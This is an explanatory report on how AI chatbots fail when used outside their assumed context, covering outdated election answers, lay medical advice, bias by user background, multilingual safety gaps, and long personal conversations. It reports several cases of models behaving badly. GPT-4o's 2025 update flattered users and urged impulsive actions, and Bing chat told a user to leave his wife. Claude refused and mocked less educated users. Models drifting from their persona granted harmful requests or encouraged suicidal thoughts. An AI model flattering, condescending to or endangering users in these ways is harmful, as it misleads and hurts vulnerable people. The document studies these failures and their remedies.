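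The model then has to choose which pages to rely on. The two most accurate models in the June test used official sites to very different degrees. Government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini's. Official pages can also be out of date, and de la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for outdated PDFs and leftover pages from earlier elections. They suspect a similar problem in Arizona, where no model scored above 70% and the scores were close together. That pattern suggests that the difficulty lay more in finding current information than in how well particular models read it.

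Models can also rely on web pages that were wrong from the start. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots made frequent errors, often because they cited inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to get trusted election data, but their chatbots still made significant errors.

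A model that always deferred to retrieved documents would fix the Arizona deadline but make the Missouri problem worse. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured this trade-off by giving six models documents with altered facts, such as changed drug doses. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered fact was wildly implausible, and more often when they had been unsure of their original answer. Those models are old now, but the problem isn't only a lack of capability, because a real change in the law and a plausible mistake can look identical in a document. To tell them apart, a model may need to check the date and publisher or find a second source.

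A more modest safeguard is to refer the user to an official source. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place but in only 33.6% of its other answers. ChatGPT can't work out a polling place without the voter's address, so it points to the official lookup tool. Referring users to official sources for deadlines too would limit the damage when the model's answer is out of date. It is also a form of Friedman and Nissenbaum's advice to state a system's limits, placed where the user will see it.

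### When the standard itself moves

Search helps less when the standard people use to judge an answer has changed. In 2010, a US statute called Rosa's Law replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in a number of federal laws. A model aligned decades earlier would have used the old term because it was then the neutral clinical choice, but by 2015 the same sentence would have offended many readers.

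Alignment training is vulnerable to changes in norms because its rules and ratings come from a short period, even though the pre-training text spans a much longer one. There is far less evidence for this problem than for outdated facts, and most leading models are replaced before deep social attitudes change much. But anyone can keep running a model with public weights for as long as they like.

A model can adapt to some changes in norms by learning new facts, without any change to its values. Since April 2024, German law has let adults grow up to three cannabis plants at home. A model that used to refuse to advise German growers only needs to learn that the law has changed, provided its training taught it to care about legality and not just to avoid the subject. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, models stuck to a safe-looking action after the reason for it had gone, which suggests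 that developers shouldn't count on models adapting this way.

Norms also change after training. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A model aligned to the expert opinion of 1970 might have recommended treatment to gay people, and access to an up-to-date legal database wouldn't have corrected it.

The main argument for updating a model's values is that it may otherwise preserve outdated ones. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), warned of "value-lock", in which language technology built on old text entrenches older and less inclusive views. Social movements change how people talk, but the new usage starts out as a small part of the written record. A model that millions of people consult could then slow the change by repeating the earlier view. The people who rate a model's answers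 for training are also probably wrong about something, whatever period they live in. *ProgressGym* (Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses text from nine centuries and 18 models trained on historical text to test whether alignment methods can follow changing values, or even anticipate them.

One argument against having a model follow every change in norms is that norms can get worse. A model that had tracked public norms in Germany through the 1930s would have learned to approve of persecution. Societies are also divided, so "society's new view" is often the view of whichever side the developer listened to. If a model automatically followed measured opinion, organized groups would have a reason to flood the measurements with their own views, and a government could shift the model's values by changing the law. Each revision of a model's values also makes its earlier safety tests less informative.

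Both sides have a point, and they disagree less once the kinds of change are separated. Van de Poel's *Design for Value Change* draws one such distinction, between the arrival of a new value and a change in how people rank or specify values they already hold. For a general-purpose model, terminology and law can mostly be treated as facts to look up for a given date. Contested moral judgments should be revised more slowly and openly, with people giving reasons and retesting the model afterward. A few protections, such as a refusal to help persecute a minority, shouldn't change with opinion at all.

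Sorting a change into the right group is the hard part, especially at the time it happens. In 1974, opponents of the 1973 decision forced a vote of the psychiatric association's members, and more than a third of those voting wanted to reverse it.

### Who bears the error

Giving the wrong number of seats in the European Parliament burdens no particular group, so it isn't bias under the 1996 definition. An outdated account of election law is more likely to burden a particular group, though much depends on whether the rule became looser or stricter.

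Now that Minnesota has loosened its rule, the old answer does no harm to a voter who lives with a registered Minnesotan, but it may stop a student in another state from voting if they know no one qualified under the old law. When a rule is loosened, an outdated answer does the most harm to the people who would have gained from the change. Better-informed voters benefit anyway, much as people with lawyers would have learned of new rulings that the British Nationality Act program lacked. This disadvantage is systematic, and it's hard to see what would make it fair. Pennsylvania loosened its rule too, but a voter there who believes the old answer will mostly just take more care over the date. The old answer could harm someone who has already mailed an undated ballot and concludes that the vote is lost.

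Arizona's deadline became stricter, which hurts voters whose signatures officials question. Whether that is bias depends on who those voters are. Washington's state auditor reported in 2022 that, in the 2020 general election, counties rejected Black voters' ballots at about four times the rate for white voters. If Arizona's pattern is at all similar, a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong deadline will still cause some groups to lose more votes than others.

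Spanish answers also had more errors from the start. In the June test, 18% of them were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 12% of the English answers.

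## Users whose knowledge, language or values differ from those assumed

Some faults depend on who is asking, unlike an outdated registration deadline, which is wrong for everyone. A model can serve an expert or a fluent English speaker well and someone else badly. Medical advice is the best-documented case. Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions, but most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no medical training.

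### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

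The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to test them without a human user.

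| Model | Names a relevant condition, working alone | Mentions one when talking to a participant | Picks the best course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Using a chatbot made participants worse at identifying what might be wrong and no better at deciding what to do about it. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in a little under half of cases, with 1.76 times the odds. Chatbot users chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, and the figure for all four groups together was 43.0%.

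The models' solo scores are a slightly unfair basis for comparison, because people who fall ill at home don't have case descriptions written by three doctors. The comparison with the control group is more informative because it compares two things a sick person could really do. It also has limits, because the participants were acting, and someone who is actually in pain can answer questions that a script doesn't cover. The conditions were also common ones, which an ordinary web search handles well.

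### Where the conversations went wrong

As the table shows, some of the models' knowledge never came up in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain.

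People without medical training don't know which details matter, so doctors ask about them. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) had two experts use an instrument designed for medical school admissions to rate twelve of the trial's longest conversations. The models were polite but rarely asked targeted questions. In one conversation, a user who had been in abdominal pain for months asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the model replied that it couldn't find any information about this.

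A missing detail could reverse GPT-4o's advice. Two participants given a scenario about bleeding around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a warning sign, so GPT-4o had some reason to treat the messages differently, but a doctor who heard the vaguer one would have asked how the headache began.

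Participants also had trouble picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In another, it recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

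Laypeople have difficulty telling good advice of this kind from bad. In a small comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally highly. Some medical knowledge may help a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4%. But qualified doctors don't always benefit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

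The usual tests poorly predicted how people would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

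### Would newer models do better?

The trial's conversations date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. A family doctor who co-authored the trial argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But most of the newer evidence comes from tests without human users.

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The most accurate model was right 74% of the time. But scores on written cases depend heavily on how the researcher poses them. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reexamined a finding that ChatGPT Health,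 a consumer feature launched in January 2026, had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They gave six recent general-purpose models the basic versions of the same four emergency cases. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to follow the original exam-style format, and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words.

All the "underestimates" in free text were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which counted as too slow on the scoring scale. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. A single-message test ends before the patient can do either, which is the point where Bean and colleagues' participants began to have trouble.

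Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at getting the information they need. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical details one at a time. Models that obtained more of the available details were more accurate, and newer models scored higher overall. But in an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who were asked clarifying questions felt better understood, spent less time checking the answer and were more likely to accept a wrong one unchanged. Asking more questions might therefore improve a model's advice but make users less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

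The closest thing to a repeat of the trial with 2025 models was in China, where 6,360 adults used either DeepSeek or a search engine to assess written cases. The registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists that trial as completed but gives no results. Without them, it is unclear how much better the public does with a current model. Higher scores for a model alone won't show this, since GPT-4o alone already got most of the answers right in 2024.

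### Worse answers because of who seems to be asking

In the trial, people got poor advice partly because they left out information. A model might also give someone a worse answer to a clear question because of who they appear to be.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models answer multiple-choice questions differently depending on the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. They described these traits in a short first-person biography placed before the question. GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model each answered 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, with and without a biography.

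On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude got 95.6% right when given no user biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 stayed above 95% throughout.

Part of the problem was that Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For example, it wouldn't tell a less educated user from a Russian village when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it could answer the question for other people. The researchers read through the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of those to highly educated ones. Some replies imitated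 the user's broken English.

These results may overstate the effect of a user's background. Llama's science score fell from 88.7% to 67.4% when the biography described a highly educated American, almost as far as for a less educated Iranian (66.0%), so some of the losses may come from having any unusual text before the question. The less educated characters were also close to caricature, such as a Texan called Jimmy who whittled wood and hadn't had "much schoolin'". Claude's imitations suggest that it sometimes treated the biography as a role to play. Few real users introduce themselves this way, but a product that saves details about its users can give the model similar information.

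Later researchers used subtler cues. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal found that signs of race, gender and age in users' writing affected models' answers about medicine, law and pay. The models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed the style of patients' messages but not the clinical facts, for instance by adding typing errors or uncertain or dramatic language. Models became roughly 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. People writing in a second language or in a panic are likely to write such messages.

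Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer models on 16 versions of each of two emergency cases. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message contained misleading reassurance. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 versions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16, and the reassurance seemed to be a large part of the reason. Because several things varied at once, this isn't evidence that Claude discriminated by race or gender. GPT-5.2's result does show that a model can give consistent advice across such differences.

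### Gaps between languages

A model's safety training may not fully carry over when users write in a language other than English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) included one scenario in which users wrote in other languages without trying to get around any safeguard. In that scenario, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text, such as Bengali and Swahili, as in languages with a lot.

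In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen and colleagues found that alignment training brought very little improvement in languages with little training text, although it worked well in languages with plenty. They concluded that the bottleneck lies in pre-training. A model that barely understands a language can't reliably recognize dangerous requests in it, however many refusals it has been trained on.

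Government institutes from several countries have since tested for such gaps together, in a 2025 exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and French. The resulting paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reports that the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the models that graded the answers, judged against human reviewers, also varied. A developer that relies on automatic graders could therefore miss a gap if the grader shares the tested model's weakness in that language.

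Yong and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that English dominated and even other major languages received little attention. This gap matters even for languages with plenty of training text, such as Spanish. In the June voting test, Spanish speakers got more wrong answers than English speakers.

### Whose values a model expresses

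Differences in values are harder to measure than wrong answers, because there is usually no answer key. The common method is to give a model questions from an opinion survey and check which groups' answers its own most resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used US polls and found that training on human feedback had moved models toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. It also found that the models poorly represented some groups, such as people over 65. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models with international survey data and found that their answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

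Later work casts doubt on how much such surveys can reveal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that a model's apparent culture could change with the format of the questions, and that its agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others. Trhlik and colleagues likewise found models whose preferences shifted between a school essay and a vlog. A survey result is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat, say, a user from Lagos who wants help with a family quarrel.

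Records of real use suggest that models mostly go along with their users, and if so, clashes of values should be rarer than the surveys imply. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analyzed the values Claude expressed in a sample drawn from 700,000 conversations. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of the conversations they examined, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. But the users in the sample had chosen Claude, and people who found its outlook alien may have stopped using it.

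A mismatch can also affect users without causing any conflict. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without an AI's autocomplete suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and shifted the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. No single suggestion was objectionable, so a grader checking each one separately would have found no misbehavior.

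### Gaps at release and gaps that appear later

In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, bias is emergent only if the product reaches people its designers didn't have in mind, as the text-heavy cash machine did. A disadvantage that already affects the people a product serves on its first day is instead preexisting or technical bias, since the developer could find it by testing with those people. The model got it from its training text, its raters or the limits of its training method.

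By this standard, most of the gaps described so far are not emergent, because non-native English speakers and people with no medical training have used ChatGPT since it came out. Some people have proposed making AI models the public's first point of contact with health services. If a health service did this with a model that developers had tested on exam questions, Bean and colleagues' result would involve a context change. Even then, it would not be bias in the 1996 sense unless the bad advice unfairly affected a particular group of patients.

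The same gap between groups of users can exist at release or emerge later. Suppose a model is three times as likely to give unsafe answers in Swahili as in English. If the developer launches it in Tanzania on the first day, the product is unequal from the start. If the developer offers it only to English speakers, and two years later a deployer uses it to run a Swahili health line, the disadvantage is emergent and begins when the line opens. The model's weights are identical in both cases, but the cases differ in who could have discovered the problem and when.

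User populations can change quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, about 80% of active users with a recognizably male or female first name had a male one. By June 2025 the figure was 48%, and use was growing much faster in the poorest countries than in the richest. OpenAI replaced the underlying model several times over this period, so the figures don't show that a fixed model treated newcomers worse. But a panel of testers chosen to match the users of early 2023 would have been a poor match for those of mid-2025.

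### Adapting to each group

A developer could respond to these gaps by making the model adapt to each user. This is sometimes clearly right, since a person in Manchester needs the British emergency number and someone who reads with difficulty needs shorter sentences. Adaptation can also help with values. When Tao and colleagues told the more recent models in their study to answer as a person from a particular country would, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results for 71 to 81% of countries and territories.

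A model that tries to adapt to a user's culture may adapt to a stereotype of it. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues found that asking a model for a particular country's perspective could produce answers that reflected harmful cultural stereotypes. Claude also adapted its replies to the Russian villager, and did so terribly. National averages also hide disagreement within a country. A woman who asks about divorce in a country where most people disapprove of it may be asking because she doesn't share that view, and a model that defers to her culture would favor the majority's view over hers.

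Common standards avoid this, but they aren't neutral either, because somebody has to write them. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its written rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with. However, the sample was too small to show much about the views of any one country, let alone the minorities within it.

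A reasonable compromise is to fit language, reading level, and information about local law and services to the user, but keep factual accuracy and the refusal to help with serious harm the same for everyone. On contested moral questions, a model can describe the main positions and work within the one the user has stated, without guessing it from a name or dialect. This will sometimes annoy people who don't regard the question as open, but it leaves the choice with them. Developers can test this approach by keeping the question fixed, varying the apparent user, and having graders compare the facts in the answers separately from the tone.

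## Long and personal conversations

People can also use a model outside its assumed context even when their language, knowledge and values match those of the expected user. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to fix spreadsheet formulas may now talk to it every night about a divorce. Developers built and tested chatbots mainly for short tasks like fixing formulas, and the conversations that outside researchers study are also short. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) reports that the average interaction in WildChat, a widely used public collection of real chats, lasts 2.5 turns per user.

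Confiding still makes up a small share of general-purpose chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. It may be more common among young people. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of US teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly, though those figures include products built for companionship.

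### Bing chat in February 2023

The first well-known case appeared in February 2023, about a week after Microsoft gave a limited group of users a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot attached. In a two-hour session, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first seven days, reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-powered answers were positive. It also reported that a few sessions had lasted two hours and that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which the company hadn't fully foreseen.

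Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone. It explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes adopted the user's tone. Microsoft expected few users to run into the second problem because it took a lot of prompting.

Within days the company capped sessions at five questions. This was a sensible fix for a search engine, since few users need to ask more, but it is much less attractive for a product whose users return for long conversations.

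### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company accidentally made a model more sycophantic and then released it.

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each involving new training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals together determine which answers become more likely, including signals for correctness, safety, following OpenAI's written rules, and pleasing users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment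 was that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The update then went through review. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had specifically asked them to look for. OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the positive test results and decided to launch the update.

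The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer Simon Willison, in his commentary on the post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. He has a point, and the A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had just trained the model to get good ratings, and a model that had learned to please people would get them whether or not its advice was good.

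### What the update caused and what the change of use caused

OpenAI also said in its account that people were now bringing intimate problems to ChatGPT, which the company "didn't see as much even a year ago", and that this use had not been a primary focus.

The sudden rise in flattery came from a model update, not a change in context. It began with new weights and went away when OpenAI restored the old ones, so running today's inputs on the release-day system would have pointed to the update.

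The change of use also made the fault more serious, because overpraising a user's decision to cut off their family can do real damage, whereas overpraising a poem is only irritating. The change also helps explain the gap in the review. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, with some questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. These tests would not necessarily catch a model that agrees too readily with an ordinary person who is upset.

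Changes in how people used the model may even have contributed to the update. If more of the ratings came from people seeking reassurance, the new reward signal would have favored reassurance more strongly. This is speculation, since OpenAI's account doesn't break down the ratings by topic.

Restoring the old version didn't solve every problem. In a later post about changes to ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called these failures rare and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

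### Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

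The wording is a little misleading, because a conversation changes the model's input and not its weights. The standing instructions may make up most of that input at the start but only a tiny fraction later, when much of the rest is text the model wrote.

Long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that models start to lose a character set out in their standing instructions within a few turns, as they pay less attention to those instructions. The model's own replies also influence what it says next. If it has spent an hour agreeing that a user's colleagues are plotting against them, a sudden objection is an unlikely continuation of the text.

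Models also tend to adopt the user's framing, as Microsoft noticed with Bing's tone. Research summarized by Jain and colleagues found that models agreed more when a prompt stated a belief in the first person than when it attributed the belief to someone else. Long personal conversations consist largely of such first-person beliefs.

Longer conversations are also riskier simply because they contain more replies. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 1% in a conversation with 10 replies and about 26% in one with 300. The risk grows even though the model hasn't become any worse. To show that safeguards weaken, a researcher has to show that the share of replies that are harmful rises as the conversation goes on.

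### Drift from the assistant character

Lu and colleagues looked inside models for one possible cause of such a rise. A pre-trained model can continue text in the voice of almost any character, and alignment training teaches it to play a helpful assistant. The researchers wanted to know how firmly a model stays in that character.

Lu and colleagues had three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles each, from consultant to ghost, with up to 1,200 answers per role. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces each word, and averaged them for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. Subtracting the average of the roles from the model's default average gives a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. Any later reply has a position along this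 axis, and a low value means that the model is far from its usual character.

Researchers tested whether the axis affects behavior by pushing the models' activations along it. Pushing toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests disguised as role-play, while pushing the other way made them misidentify themselves. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and then asked what it was, it normally said it was a language model developed in China. After being pushed away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

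The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with a second model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations for each target model in each of four areas, and repeated this with three different models as the user. The target models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three target models did this, whichever model played the user.

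As a model drifts, its position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, and much less on where the model already was. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Replies tended to fall low on the axis after emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and high after practical questions. In one conversation, Qwen had been playing a broker of inside information and had consistently granted harmful requests. A series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back toward the assistant character, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

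This suggests that the subject of a conversation matters at least as much as its length. A developer that tests only long coding sessions could conclude that its model is stable, because coding questions keep bringing the model back to its usual character. But 15 turns is short compared with months of daily conversation, so these experiments can't rule out a separate effect of length that appears much later.

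A model that has moved away from the assistant character is more likely to give harmful answers, but doesn't always do so. Lu and colleagues tested this in two-turn exchanges, in which the model first took on a role and then received a harmful request. Its distance from the assistant character after the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers. Playing an angel moved a model about as far as playing a demon, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers. Replies that stayed close to the assistant character were very rarely harmful.

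The evidence of harm in longer conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, the user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama grew more intimate with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged their suicidal thoughts.

The researchers also tried a remedy they call activation capping. Write *h* for the activations at one layer of the network, *v* for the axis (scaled to length 1) and *τ* for the lowest position allowed. The rule is

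*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position on the axis. If this is above *τ*, nothing happens. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of *v* to bring it back up to *τ*. Applied across several layers of Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the case studies with capping, Qwen answered the user's theory with appropriate caution, and Llama recognized the suicidal thoughts as serious distress.

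None of the three models was a leading one when the paper came out, and all three ran without step-by-step reasoning. The main experiment used simulated users. The work is good evidence that a model can easily drift from the character it was taught in alignment training, but it doesn't show how often that happens in the products people confide in.

If the same pattern holds in those products, it is closer to bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense than most harm from long conversations is. Users' emotional vulnerability would itself be one of the things that make the model behave worse, so the harm would fall systematically on people who were already struggling.

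### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues recruited 38 US college students. For two weeks, each student sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini in a single continuing conversation. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, and the average conversation reached about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers then asked five models for personal advice. A model received either no background, an invented conversation, a student's real conversation, or a memory profile, which is a summary of a user like those that commercial chatbots keep. Another model judged whether the advice included any criticism of the person asking. The researchers considered a model more sycophantic if its advice included criticism less often.

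Memory profiles had the largest effect in three of the five models. Compared with no background, they raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with profiles, but its sycophancy rose 25% with real conversations and 15% with invented ones. In GPT-5.1, neither real conversations nor profiles made a significant difference.

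A profile is a summary, so length alone can't explain its larger effect in three models. Knowing something about the user seems to be enough. But Llama's response to invented conversations suggests that length also matters, since those conversations revealed nothing about a real person. Both causes probably exist, in proportions that vary by model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. This experiment provides some evidence of one, at least for certain models, while GPT-5.1's result suggests that the effect is avoidable.

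The models also reflected a student's politics more strongly, but only when they could infer those politics correctly. When they could, students rated political explanations roughly a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

The students mostly used the chatbot for ordinary things, and the study wasn't designed to recruit people in crisis. Even so, two weeks of everyday questions were enough to make several models less willing to criticize. The results don't show what months of intimate conversation would do.

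### Rare problems among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many people show signs of crisis or unusual attachment when they use ChatGPT. The last column of the table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per 100 million weekly users |
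|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 70,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 150,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 150,000 |

Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At that size, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Even if the model responded well to 99% of them, 12,000 people a week who were showing signs of suicidal planning or intent would get a poor response. (The three rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.)

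OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially, because rare events are hard to count. If 100 out of a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. About one flag in twelve would be correct, and counting flags would overestimate the number of such messages about elevenfold.

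In the same post, OpenAI estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. Mental health clinicians who separately compared answers in difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a test built from long conversations. It chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often the models fail in real long conversations.

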